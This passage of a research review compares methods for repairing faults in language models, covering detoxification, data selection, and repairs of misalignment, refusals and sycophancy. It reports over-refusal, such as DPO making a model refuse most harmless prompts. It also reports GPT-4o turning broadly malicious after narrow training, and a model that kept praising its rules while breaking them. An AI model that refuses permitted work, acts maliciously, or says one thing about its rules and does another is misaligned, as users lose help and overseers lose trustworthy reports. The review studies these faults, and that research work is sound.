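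The collapse is partly due to how the researchers ran that baseline. When they repeated it on GPT-2 and stopped once perplexity had risen by more than a fifth, perplexity ended 23% higher instead of 407%, and bias still fell by 83%. FORGE's output-layer version reduced bias less, by 72%, but raised perplexity only about a third as much. The feed-forward version did better on both measures, reducing bias by 94% and raising perplexity by 3%. Hsu and colleagues did not report such a check for the larger models, where the baseline did worst.

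FORGE also uses toxicity scores both to choose its edits and to judge the result, so some of the improvement may come from avoiding words that the classifier rates as highly toxic. A second classifier or human raters could check this.

In all five models, the output-layer version changed its weights by a smaller proportion than the feed-forward version but raised perplexity more. This agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that the size of a weight change is a poor predictor of what a model forgets.

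Hsu and colleagues also ran a kind of causal test that is missing for IRepair. In two models, they switched off the feed-forward part of one layer at a time and measured how far toxicity fell. In Llama-3.2-1B, the effect peaked about two thirds of the way through the network, just within the range that the feed-forward version edits, and that version reduced bias more. In Qwen2.5-3B, the effect peaked close to the output, and the output-layer version did better. The test suggests that the best place for a repair differs between model families, though two models are too few to establish a rule.

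FORGE cannot be ranked against the other five methods because Hsu and colleagues did not compare it with DAPT, DPO or IRepair. Its percentages cannot be compared with IRepair+KL's 89%, although they look similar, because the tests were too different. In the FORGE experiments, the unrepaired models averaged only 0.11 to 0.15 on Detoxify's scale from 0 to 1, and the prompts were not selected to provoke abuse from every model.

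### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Neither Imtiaz and colleagues nor Li and Wang combined DPO with a KL penalty on normal text. They tested DAPT and IRepair with and without the penalty but DPO only in its standard form, whose loss contains no normal text. When DAPT+KL beats DPO, it is therefore unclear whether the reason is the training examples or the extra protection. The missing method would use the loss

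L = −ln σ(βh) + w · KL( p ‖ p_ref ) on normal text

where h is the log-ratio gap from the DPO loss and w sets the strength of the penalty. It might help most on GPT-2 XL, where DPO raised the summed perplexity from 47.4 to 72.4 in Li and Wang's runs. The standard deviation on LAMBADA alone was 14.6 points, so some of those runs damaged the model far more than others.

Researchers would isolate the penalty's effect by training each method with and without it over the same range of learning rates. They would choose the rate separately for each model, since using one shared rate may explain why DAPT failed on GPT-2 XL. They would also give each method the same number of trials, because a method with more settings to adjust can otherwise gain from a longer search.

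Testing each method at a single stopping point is not enough to compare them, because any repair can be made stronger by accepting more drift. Saving the model at several stages of training would remove the need for combined scores, because researchers could compare drift at equal toxicity, as Wang and colleagues did for part of their DAPT study.

The final tests would use the full set of challenge prompts, all unseen during tuning, and at least five seeds for each method. A single version of one classifier would score all the outputs together. Measuring drift would require direct tests of knowledge, reasoning and different dialects. Results for each run would be more informative than averages, because a method that fails in two runs out of five poses a different problem from one that always leaves a little toxicity.

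## How much do the choice and number of repair examples matter?

With DPO, half the data always removed less toxicity than the full set, and the choice of half made little difference. With DAPT, a well-chosen half sometimes worked as well as the full set, but many of the differences between selection methods were small enough to be due to chance. Most of this evidence comes from Li and Wang, who designed their study to answer this question.

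### Five ways to choose half the examples

The simplest method is to choose repair examples at random. K-Center selects varied examples instead. It uses an encoder, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, with similar embeddings for texts with similar meanings. K-Center starts with a random example and repeatedly adds the one whose embedding is farthest from that of its nearest selected example.

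The next two methods select examples by difficulty. GraNd ranks the examples by the norm of their loss gradient and keeps those with the largest norms, because the model may learn more from examples that are hard to fit. CCS (coverage-centric coreset selection) also scores each example's difficulty, but divides the range of scores into equal intervals and draws the same number of examples from each.

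Li and Wang designed the fifth method, Semantic-Aware Prioritized Sampling (SAPS), which works as follows:

1. A fixed encoder, separate from the model under repair, computes an embedding for each example.
2. The software compresses the embeddings to fewer dimensions to remove redundancy and noise.
3. It groups the examples into clusters, whose number should reflect how many kinds of text the data contains.
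4. Within each cluster, it ranks the examples by distance from the centre and keeps the farthest ones, here half of them.
5. It combines the selected examples from all the clusters.

A "soft" version of SAPS picks at random within each cluster, so comparing the two versions isolates the effect of preferring distant examples.

Li and Wang call the distant examples "boundary" samples and expect them to be informative because they are ambiguous. "Peripheral" is a more accurate term, because distance from the centre shows only that an example is unusual for its cluster. The example may not be close to another cluster or to any border between toxic and harmless text.

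### Results with half the data

The table gives average toxicity scores for GPT-2 XL, which scored 44.8 before repair.

| Selection | DAPT | DAPT+KL | DPO | IRepair | IRepair+KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.9 | 23.2 | 36.4 | 19.1 | 31.7 |
| K-Center | 10.8 | 36.2 | 37.7 | 27.2 | 20.1 |
| GraNd | 18.6 | 28.3 | 41.3 | 18.2 | 29.7 |
| CCS | 27.7 | 28.6 | 39.5 | 21.9 | 20.9 |
| SAPS, soft | 15.6 | 16.5 | 40.7 | 23.1 | 27.9 |
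| SAPS | 11.3 | 5.3 | 36.3 | 20.5 | 17.4 |
| All data | 12.8 | 14.9 | 27.0 | 15.3 | 10.5 |

For DAPT, average scores ranged from 10.8 to 27.7 depending on how the examples were chosen, but this difference could be due to chance. Repeated runs of the same combination had standard deviations of 5.5 to 14.6 points. Assuming five runs each, six equally good selection methods would typically produce averages about 12 points apart from lowest to highest, compared with the 17 points observed.

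The rankings also differed between repair methods. K-Center was the best choice for DAPT and the worst for DAPT+KL, although both methods train on the good responses with the same next-token loss.

DAPT caused less drift when it used half the data. On GPT-2 XL, it raised LAMBADA perplexity from 28.8 to between 37 and 39, compared with 44.3 when it used the full set. When SAPS or K-Center selected the half, DAPT removed about as much toxicity as it did with the full set and damaged the model less.

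Selection may matter more when the candidates are more varied. *Get more for less* (2024) detoxified GPT-2 by continued training on 10,000 or 20,000 texts chosen from a general web collection. Its selection method reduced toxicity more than random selection did. Most web text has little to do with toxicity, whereas every example in the standard repair data already contains a suitable response.

### Do peripheral examples help?

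SAPS gave the lowest toxicity of the six options in 9 of the 20 combinations of model and repair method. None of the nine was on Pythia, where random selection was best for three of the five repair methods. In one of the nine, DAPT+KL on GPT-Neo, the repair failed even with SAPS. Toxicity rose from 39.7 to 41.1, and it rose further with the other options.

In the more informative comparison, with soft SAPS, preferring peripheral examples gave lower toxicity on all four models for both DAPT and DAPT+KL, by an average of 5 points. If the preference made no difference, the chance of all eight comparisons favouring it would be about 1 in 256. For the other three repair methods, it helped in only 5 of 12 comparisons.

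Li and Wang also varied the share of peripheral examples while keeping the subset the same size. On GPT-2 XL, raising the share from none to all reduced toxicity from 21.8 to 11.3 with DAPT and from 26.5 to 5.3 with DAPT+KL. Given the spread between runs, the first drop could be chance, but the second is less likely to be. With IRepair, toxicity was lowest, at 10.8, when a quarter of the examples were peripheral, and higher when more were. The share had less effect on Pythia.

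These results give a developer using DAPT on a model like GPT-2 XL some reason to prefer peripheral examples, but they do not show that such examples are better for repair in general.

### Is DPO robust to the choice of pairs?

Li and Wang conclude that DPO is robust to data selection because it learns from the comparison within each pair rather than from the content of the examples. After DPO on half the data, GPT-2 XL's toxicity was between 36 and 41, whichever half they used. But those scores are close to the unrepaired model's 44.8, while DPO on the full data lowered toxicity to 27.0. DPO may have looked insensitive to the choice of examples because training on half the data barely changed the model.

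The drift measurements support this reading. DPO with half the data left GPT-2 XL's LAMBADA perplexity between 28.9 and 29.7, almost the same as before repair, while using all the data raised it to 44.8.

The next table gives DPO's toxicity scores on all four models. The middle column covers all six ways of selecting half the data.

| Model | Before repair | Half the data | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
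| GPT-2 Large | 41.9 | 34.4 to 38.5 | 30.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 44.8 | 36.3 to 41.3 | 27.0 |
| GPT-Neo | 39.7 | 31.1 to 33.8 | 23.5 |
| Pythia | 39.0 | 19.0 to 19.8 | 12.2 |

The Pythia results are the best evidence that the choice of pairs matters little, since training on half the data roughly halved the model's toxicity however the pairs were chosen. The six averages are closer together than the reported spread between runs would suggest. If each were an average of five independent runs, they would usually span about 5 points, so the runs may have shared random seeds.

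DPO's repair was weaker with half the data, probably partly because it trained for fewer steps. In the earlier study by Imtiaz and colleagues, DPO stopped before using half of the pairs, so a random half should have been enough for an equally long run. But Li and Wang took half of "the data volume used by the original repair methods", which could mean half of the examples each method used before stopping, and therefore a shorter run.

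Their timings support the same conclusion. SAPS does not depend on the repair method, yet selecting data for GPT-2 Large took 1.7 seconds for DPO and 10.3 seconds for IRepair, so DPO seems to have had a much smaller pool. DPO also trained on a random half of the data in 43% to 53% of the time it took on the full data, which suggests about half as many steps.

However, the number of steps does not easily explain the results with larger subsets. With SAPS-selected pairs, DPO on GPT-2 XL left toxicity at about 42 with 10% of the data, between 36 and 38 with 30% to 90%, and at 27.0 with the full set. If the number of steps explained this pattern, the last tenth of the data should not reduce toxicity more than all the data between 30% and 90%.

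One possible explanation is that some full-data runs changed the model far more than others. The half-data runs hardly differed from one another, with a standard deviation of less than 1 point in LAMBADA perplexity. The learning-rate schedule may also have differed. Imtiaz and colleagues lowered the rate linearly during training, so it would have fallen faster on smaller subsets if the schedule's length depended on the amount of data. Training on each subset for the same number of steps, with the same schedule, would separate the effect of the data from that of the training length.

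Other research also suggests that the choice of data can affect DPO's results. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) divided the UltraFeedback preference data into three sets by the difference in rating between the two responses in each pair. Training on pairs with larger differences produced models that won more comparisons on a chat benchmark. In the toxicity data, every pair contrasts an ordinary continuation with a deliberately toxic one, so there may be little to gain from choosing among the pairs. The choice could matter much more for refusals, where Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs of similar responses did harm.

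The selection methods may also suit DPO poorly. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) argues that methods developed for single instruction examples, including those based on diversity or gradients, do not transfer well to preference pairs. According to *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), the value of a pair also depends on the model and the training settings. A method that uses only the text, such as SAPS, cannot take these into account.

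### Why a score of 238% can mean a weak repair

To compare a subset with the full data, Li and Wang use the Repair Proximity Score (RPS):

RPS = (toxicity before repair − toxicity after subset repair) / (toxicity before repair − toxicity after full repair) × 100%

A score of 100% means the subset removed as much toxicity as the full data. If the full data removed very little, the denominator is small, so even a minor improvement from the subset produces a very high score.

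The highest score in the main comparison is 238%, for DAPT+KL on Pythia with a random half of the data. The full data reduced toxicity by only 3.0 points, from 39.0 to 35.9, while the random half reduced it by 7.3 points, to 31.7. On the same model, DPO with a random half scored only 74%, although it reduced toxicity by 19.9 points, almost three times as much as DAPT+KL did with a random half.

Another problem is that the published scores for GPT-2 XL divide every method's improvement by 34.3 points, the improvement IRepair+KL achieved with the full data, instead of by that method's own full-data improvement. DPO with a random half of the data therefore appears to achieve 24% of its full repair, when the correct figure is 47%.

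The Repair Efficiency Score (RES) is meant to reward using less data:

RES = RPS / √(share of the data used)

The efficiency score has the same weakness as the proximity score. When every subset contains half the data, the formula multiplies all the scores by about 1.41 and leaves their order unchanged. At 10% of the data, it multiplies them by 3.16, which would give DAPT+KL on Pythia an efficiency score of about 295% for removing 2.8 points of toxicity. The formula also ignores the time needed to select the data.

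### Does more data help?

Li and Wang tested SAPS on GPT-2 XL and Pythia, using 10% to 90% of the data. The table shows some of their proximity scores converted back into toxicity scores.

| Model and method | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, DAPT+KL | 5.3 | 29.9 | 14.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, IRepair+KL | 17.4 | 21.5 | 10.5 |
| Pythia, DAPT+KL | 32.1 | 31.4 | 35.9 |

DAPT+KL did worse on GPT-2 XL when it used more than 50% of the repair examples, which the paper attributes to redundant or noisy examples. If that were the reason, the full set should have done at least as badly as the 90% subset, but it left only half as much toxicity. The two training sets were almost the same, so much of the difference between their results is probably chance.

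They also conclude that the larger Pythia makes better use of additional data, because its proximity score with DAPT+KL rose from 93% at 10% of the data to 250% at 90%. Over the same range, its toxicity score fell from 36.1 to 31.4, and most of that gain disappeared with the full set. The improvement was less than 5 points and the repair left most of the toxicity in place, so this is weak evidence about model size.

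The case for using all the data is clearer for IRepair+KL. With 10% of the data, it did not reduce toxicity on GPT-2 XL. On GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, every half-size subset left more toxicity than the full set did. On Pythia, however, five of the six half-size subsets left less toxicity than the full set.

### Which advice survives?

The clearest practical difference between the selection methods was how long they took. Random selection took 0.1 seconds, SAPS 2 to 10 seconds, K-Center up to three and a half minutes, GraNd up to 43 minutes, and CCS between 12 minutes and 3.7 hours. In 18 of the 20 combinations, selecting half the data with CCS and training on it took longer than training on all the data. Neither CCS nor GraNd improved the repairs consistently enough to justify the extra time.

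Even the faster methods saved less than an hour per run, because the full repairs took only 12 to 90 minutes. They also choose from examples that already exist, so they do not reduce the work of producing them. For models of this size, a developer who already has the full set has little reason to use only part of it with DPO or IRepair+KL. Li and Wang's recommendation to use minimal subsets with DPO is particularly hard to defend, since using 10% of the data reduced GPT-2 XL's toxicity by less than 3 points.

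For DAPT and DAPT+KL, SAPS uses few enough resources to try alongside a random subset of the same size. The developer should repeat both with several seeds, because the worse one could easily score higher in a single run.

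## Do these methods repair other faults in instruction-tuned models?

Researchers have used both continued training and DPO to correct other faults in instruction-tuned models, the kind used in chat assistants. Some repairs worked with a few hundred examples, but others had no effect or made the model refuse harmless requests. Few studies used the same examples for both methods, and their results don't consistently favour either one.

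### Why the toxicity results may not carry over

The models in the shared toxicity test only continue text. Developers turn such a base model into an instruction-tuned one by training it on requests and responses, and usually on preferences as well. The model learns to refuse dangerous requests, answer harmless ones, keep to the subject and stop when an answer is complete. A repair can damage any of these behaviours, and perplexity on Wikipedia text is a poor measure of them.

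The faults also differ in how much they depend on the prompt. A swearword is unwanted after almost any prompt, so a repair can succeed by making certain words less likely everywhere. "Yes, that's right" is sycophantic only when the user is wrong, and detailed instructions are harmful only when the request is dangerous. If the model learns to avoid such responses altogether, it will fail to agree with users who are right and withhold instructions for safe tasks. Researchers therefore need to test both prompts that bring out the fault and similar prompts for which the same kind of response would be correct.

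The usual counterpart of DAPT for instruction-tuned models is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on good responses, which uses the same next-token loss. Many of the studies below train only LoRA adapters, so they adjust far fewer parameters than the full updates in the toxicity test.

### Broad misalignment after narrow training

A KL penalty can help prevent emergent misalignment while a model trains on narrow bad data, but a developer who discovers the problem after training needs a repair. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI studied such a repair in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Another copy of GPT-4o, trained on bad advice about car maintenance, suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

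The researchers tested each model on 44 prompts. A GPT-4o grader counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. After the insecure-code training, further training on only 200 good examples suppressed the misalignment completely, even when the examples were not about alignment.

This fault was probably easy to correct because GPT-4o had behaved well before a short run of bad training, whereas GPT-2's toxicity comes from its pretraining data. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also found that a single feature in GPT-4o's activations, which they call a "toxic persona", strongly controlled the misalignment. Pushing the original model's activations towards this feature made the model misaligned, and pushing a misaligned model's activations away from it suppressed the misalignment. A few examples may be enough when one feature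 accounts for so much of the behaviour, so 200 is not a general estimate of how many examples a repair needs.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, compared SFT with preference training as ways to restore safe behaviour. They tried to undo the safety training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it by training them on harmful answers to 390 questions, then tried to repair the models with six methods. Four were forms of SFT that each train a different small set of parameters. The other two were the preference methods DPO and ORPO. ORPO combines the next-token loss with a comparison of the preferred and rejected responses, and it uses no reference model.

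The six methods had reasonably equal data, since all of them could use the same questions and safe responses, although the preference methods also used the unsafe ones. The researchers tested safety on 1,900 harmful questions, with three automatic classifiers voting on each answer. They measured general ability as average accuracy on four benchmarks, covering knowledge, mathematics, reading and physical common sense.

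DPO usually restored more safety in Llama than the other methods did, except in versions that had been misaligned with LoRA or QLoRA, two of the supervised fine-tuning methods. It also reduced general ability the most. Zhang and colleagues call this loss slight in their summary but notable in their discussion of Llama. Gemma's general ability stayed stable.

Unnecessary repairs can also do harm, as they did with Gemma. Only ORPO had misaligned it. When the researchers "repaired" versions that had resisted misalignment, three of the six methods (LoRA, QLoRA and ORPO) made the model less safe. Repairs using a second, smaller set of preference data were also less effective.

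### When a perfect DPO margin changes nothing

DPO can fit its training pairs almost perfectly without changing what a model writes. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) describe three failed attempts to make their 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese models refuse harmful requests.

The first attempt used pairs from an existing data set, which contained none of the model's own responses. The second followed the usual advice more closely by pairing good refusals with harmful answers the model had given. The table shows its two rounds of training, both with β at 0.1. The third attempt used about 28,400 pairs made by other researchers, along with a second public data set.

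| Learning rate | Steps | Final margin | Pairs ranked correctly | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000005 | 24 | 0.006 | 56% | No effect |
| 0.000001 | 153 | 1.03 | About 100% | 0 of 16 |

Likelihood displacement cannot explain the second round, because the chosen refusals became more likely. Their implicit reward rose to 0.85. Dividing by β gives an increase of 8.5 in log-probability, which made the refusals about 4,900 times as likely as before. The harmful answers fell to about a sixth of their earlier probability.

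Menezes and colleagues point out that the margin in training comes from stored responses, so most of the predictions behind it are made partway through a refusal. In use, the model has to start the refusal itself.

Suppose training raises the probability of a refusal's first token from 0.001 to 0.01. This adds only 2.3 to the log-probability of the response, and later tokens can supply the other 6.2. The margin then looks excellent, but the model still starts with something other than a refusal 99% of the time, and it never refuses if it always picks the most probable token.

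DPO may still be able to teach refusals despite this failure. In Cherednichenko and Klypa's experiments, DPO made harmful requests succeed far less often, but those models had already resisted more than half of them. Manacá-1B-Instruct-2 refused only about 1% to 3% before its safety training, so DPO had little existing behaviour to strengthen. The run that fit the preference pairs also lasted only 153 steps at a low learning rate, and longer training might have changed the first token of the model's replies. The test used only 16 prompts, so even a model with a true refusal rate of almost 20% could have refused none of them by chance.

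### Teaching refusals with supervised fine-tuning

Menezes and colleagues then trained the model directly on refusals, mixed with helpful answers to harmless requests and general instruction data. Their first version refused every harmful test request but also half of the harmless ones. They corrected this by changing the mixture.

| Version | Refusals | Helpful answers | General examples | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
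|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 1,539 | 145 | 200 | 100% | 50.0% |
| v3 | 1,539 | 145 | 1,700 | 87.5% | 23.5% |
| v4 | 1,539 | 280 | 1,700 | 93.8% | 11.8% |

The additional helpful answers in v4 covered cases such as a user asking how to help a friend in crisis, which v3 had sometimes refused. On a larger test, v4 refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. The researchers read the six responses to harmful requests that their automatic check had not counted as refusals, and found only one harmful.

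The general examples have the same role as normal text in DAPT. To isolate their effect, Menezes and colleagues trained six more versions in which these examples made up 10% to 60% of the data, with everything else fixed. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 11 out of 34 at a 10% share to 2 at 50%, then rose to 4 at 60%. The models refused all 16 harmful requests at shares up to 30%, and 14 or 15 at higher shares. The large improvement between 10% and 50% is convincing, but the choice between 40%, 50% and 60% depends on differences of one or two prompts, with a single training run at each share.

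Drift in other abilities is harder to judge because the model was already weak at them before the repair. Its scores on Brazilian school and law exams were close to guessing before and after. Its score on a test of following exact formatting instructions fell from 27.8% to 22.2%. The published percentages fit a test of 36 prompts, in which case the difference is only two prompts.

SFT and DPO used different training examples, and two of the three DPO attempts used the first generation of the model, so SFT's success does not show that it works better than DPO. SFT did have one clear advantage in this setting, because its loss directly includes the first token of each refusal, whatever happens to the competing answer.

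### Why DPO made a model refuse harmless requests

Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Safe at the Margins*, tested SFT and DPO on abusive language in Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. They repaired SEA-Lion-v2.1-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3, using texts from local online forums. GPT-4o wrote refusals for the unsafe prompts. The model's own answers served as the bad responses to unsafe prompts and the good responses to safe ones.

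They also tested KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), a relative of DPO that learns from single responses labelled good or bad. It can therefore train on the safe prompts, which each had one good response and no bad one. DPO needs pairs of responses, so it could use only the unsafe prompts.

The table gives the results on 12,500 unsafe and 12,500 safe prompts.

| Training | Toxic responses to unsafe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
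|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| SFT | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| KTO | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| SFT, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |

DPO alone made the model refuse more than two thirds of the safe prompts. Every chosen response in its training data was a refusal, so refusing everything would always lower the loss. The last two rows compare KTO and DPO when both start from the same model and train only on unsafe prompts. The KTO model refused more safe prompts than the DPO model did, so most of the damage came from the lack of safe examples rather than from the DPO loss.

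Lim and colleagues conclude that KTO works better because it can use more kinds of data, which is a practical advantage when pairs are scarce. But a developer could also make pairs for safe prompts, with a helpful answer as the chosen response and an unnecessary refusal as the rejected one. The comparison between SFT and DPO also does not show which loss is better, since only SFT could learn from safe prompts.

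After SFT, the model refused 98.5% of the unsafe prompts, yet the classifier rated 9.8% of its responses as toxic, so at least 8.3% must have counted as both refusals and toxic responses. Some refusals may have repeated abusive words from the prompt, since the researchers gave GPT-4o a list of harmful Singlish terms when it wrote the training refusals. They claim a 99% reduction in toxicity, but the measured rate fell by 83%, from 50.5% to 8.7%, with their preferred combination of SFT and KTO.

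### Sycophancy that depends on a few words

A sycophantic response may contain only a few wrong words. *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Chinese dialogues for autism therapy. The model plays the therapist, and the researchers count a response as sycophantic if it praises a child's wrong answer or follows the child's attempt to change the subject.

They first trained three chat models on real therapy dialogues. They then made 912 preference pairs from dialogues in which the child gave a wrong or evasive answer. For each pair, a therapist model wrote one response, and GPT-4.1 edited it as little as possible to produce the other. The table shows how often an expert judged the models' responses to 182 test dialogues free of sycophancy.

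| Training | Llama3-Chinese-8B | Yi-1.5-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 32.4% | 35.2% |
| SFT on therapy dialogues | 60.4% | 64.8% | 57.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | 79.7% | 81.3% | 87.9% |
| SFT, then TD-DPO | 89.0% | 90.7% | 92.9% |

The DPO models clearly improved on the SFT models. But they had first gone through the same SFT and then trained on new examples aimed at reducing sycophancy, so the comparison does not show whether DPO works better than SFT.

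DPO also damaged ordinary dialogue by making models more likely to fall into repetitive loops. The next table shows this for Qwen on a separate test set of ordinary therapy dialogues. Bhatia and colleagues also used SimPO, a preference method that doesn't need a reference model.

| Training | Average length in tokens | Responses of 30 tokens or more | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
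| SFT | 10.3 | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| SFT, then DPO | 19.3 | 13.5% | 4.3% |
| SFT, then SimPO | 9.1 | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| SFT, then TD-DPO | 10.3 | 2.9% | 0.9% |

Lai and colleagues traced the loops to the marker that ends a response. Given a reference response from the sycophancy test, the DPO model assigned a much lower probability to stopping at the right place than the SFT model did. They also measured how far each token's loss had moved from its value under the SFT model. DPO and TD-DPO changed the loss by similar amounts on words that differed between the good and bad responses, but DPO changed it more on the shared words, and those changes did nothing to correct the sycophancy.

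TD-DPO reduces them by weighting the tokens of the rejected response. In the DPO loss, it replaces that response's log-probability, under both the current model and the reference model, with

Σ wₜ · ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The weight wₜ is 2 for tokens that differ from the chosen response and 0.5 for tokens in shared passages. These values worked best in the researchers' tests. Suppose the rejected response is "Well done! What colour is it?" and the chosen one is "Try again. What colour is it?" Lowering the log-probability of "Well done!" counts four times as much as lowering the log-probability of the question by the same amount.

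The chosen response keeps a weight of 1 throughout, so for shared text, the upward push from the chosen response is stronger than the downward push from the rejected one. If the end marker counts as shared text, this difference could also help keep responses short. SimPO avoided the loops without this weighting, but it left more sycophancy than TD-DPO in all three models.

The sycophancy test contains only wrong and evasive answers, so a therapist model that never praised a child would get a perfect score. Lai and colleagues partly address this with a second data set, in which the model should accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones. After training on 90% of that data, TD-DPO was 73.5% accurate on the rest, compared with 70.8% for DPO. This 2.7-point gap is much smaller than the gap between the two methods on the Llama and Yi models in the first test.

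### What automated researchers chose for each fault

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for repairs of ten faults. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, read earlier research, wrote training programs and tested the results on public benchmarks. The models under repair had 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each repair could take about half an hour on one graphics processor, and the evaluation rejected any model that became significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

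The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total, and their choices varied by fault:

- For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.
- For power seeking, 95% used preference training, mostly DPO.
- For jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), the methods combined safety fine-tuning with edits to the direction in the activations that controls refusal.

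These shares do not show which method works best. The researchers attribute the agents' choices mainly to the dominant literature on each fault, so an agent might favour DPO because earlier studies had used it. Jailbreaks and hiding uncertainty provide better evidence, because there the agents switched from SFT to preference training once it scored higher. But they changed the data and other details along with the loss, so the two methods were not compared on equal terms.

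The best methods also reduced each fault on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and on larger models. But the repairs were often far from complete. In two runs on sycophancy with the full system, the best methods closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one.

One experiment used a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some supervised training but not most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 created about 2,400 examples to train it further. The resulting model scored 65% in an automated behaviour audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Because Sonnet 5 could change only the data, the result provides no evidence about whether to use SFT or DPO. It suggests that a few thousand well-chosen examples can have a large effect on a current model, at least on the ten faults that the audit covered.

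### Training on documents about the wanted behaviour

Some developers continue training on documents that describe how a model should behave, instead of dialogues that demonstrate the behaviour. This is closer to the original DAPT. Researchers call this training alignment midtraining when it comes between pretraining and instruction tuning. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which used synthetic documents to teach Llama 3.1 8B compassion, describes its approach as mechanically equivalent to synthetic document fine-tuning.

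In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably such documents influence later behaviour. They used models of up to about 110 billion parameters and up to a billion tokens of training text, half from synthetic documents and half from ordinary pretraining text.

In their main experiment, a model assigns ships to trading routes. One set of documents describes dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and another describes dispatchers who maximise profit. The training has three stages:

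1. The base model trains on one set of documents.
2. It learns to follow instructions from ordinary chat examples.
3. It trains on 8,192 dispatch decisions in which the charter and the profit motive lead to the same choice.

The researchers then gave the models decisions in which the two motives conflict. GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, followed the charter in 90% of cases after training on the charter documents, and maximised profit in 92% after training on the profit documents. The examples were identical in both cases, so the documents determined what the model learned from them.

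This effect was easy to override. When 164 of the examples in the third stage (2%) favoured profit over the charter, the charter model followed the charter in only 13% of cases, even though it had trained on 190 million tokens of text in the first stage. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its rules would have missed the change.

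The documents also taught rules only weakly when the third stage did not demonstrate them. In another experiment, that stage demonstrated five of the seven rules. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two in 53% of cases with the charter documents and 19% without them. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the figure rose only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank further when the researchers used general descriptions in place of documents that showed models following these two rules.

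Although Baines and colleagues did not repair finished chat models, their results suggest that a developer should demonstrate the wanted behaviour directly rather than rely on descriptions of it. They also suggest that if 200 good examples can correct a model, as they did with GPT-4o, a similar number of bad ones in later training might undo the correction.

### Continued training before DPO

Continued training can also affect how much damage a later DPO stage does. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested this on OLMo-2-1B, a base model with about a billion parameters. They started from a version trained on 49 billion tokens and trained copies of it on another 500 million tokens of different kinds of text. One copy trained on educational web pages, and another on safety text containing harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and criticism or revision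 of those drafts.

Every copy then went through the same SFT, which taught it to refuse harmful requests, and then the same DPO on general preferences. After SFT, the web and safety copies were within about a point of each other on refusals, general ability and following instructions. The table shows how many percentage points each copy's refusal rate fell during DPO, averaged over three runs.

| Harmful requests from | Web text | Safety text |
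|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The DPO stage was aimed at helpfulness, so the loss of refusals was an unintended side effect. Training on safety text reduced this loss by about a quarter, although tests after SFT had shown no advantage. The effect is not specific to DPO, since reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task also reduced refusals, by 16.9 points after training on web text and 6.1 points after training on safety text.

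The kind of text and its place in the training order both mattered. Text about norms and how models should behave gave no consistent protection, even though it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text. A separate test trained model copies on the same safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders. The copies lost an average of 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 when it came first.

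The same amount of text would probably do little to repair a finished model. In the main experiment, the 500 million tokens amounted to about 1% of the model's earlier training. When Lu and colleagues used a version already trained on 4 trillion tokens, the protection shrank to about half a point. The safety text also made the model refuse more harmless requests and lowered its average score on four general benchmarks by about 0.9 points. A separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' responses were.

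The order of training also matters when the preference pairs come from a different kind of task than the one the model will face. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, used preferences about summaries of Reddit posts to train models that also had to summarise news. Their study concerned adaptation rather than repair, but a developer repairing a fault may also have preference pairs for only some of the prompts that trigger it.

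The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is the share of cases, excluding ties, in which an automatic judge preferred the model's summary to a human-written one.

| SFT before DPO on Reddit preferences | Win rate, Reddit | Win rate, news |
|---|---|---|
| News only | 67.8% | 56.8% |
| Reddit and news mixed | 87.7% | 68.5% |
| News, then Reddit | 91.9% | 65.6% |

DPO worked much better when the model had already trained on examples from the same source as the preference pairs, and the benefit extended to news. This result fits DPO's failure in the Manacá models, which had hardly learned to refuse before they trained on preferences about refusals.

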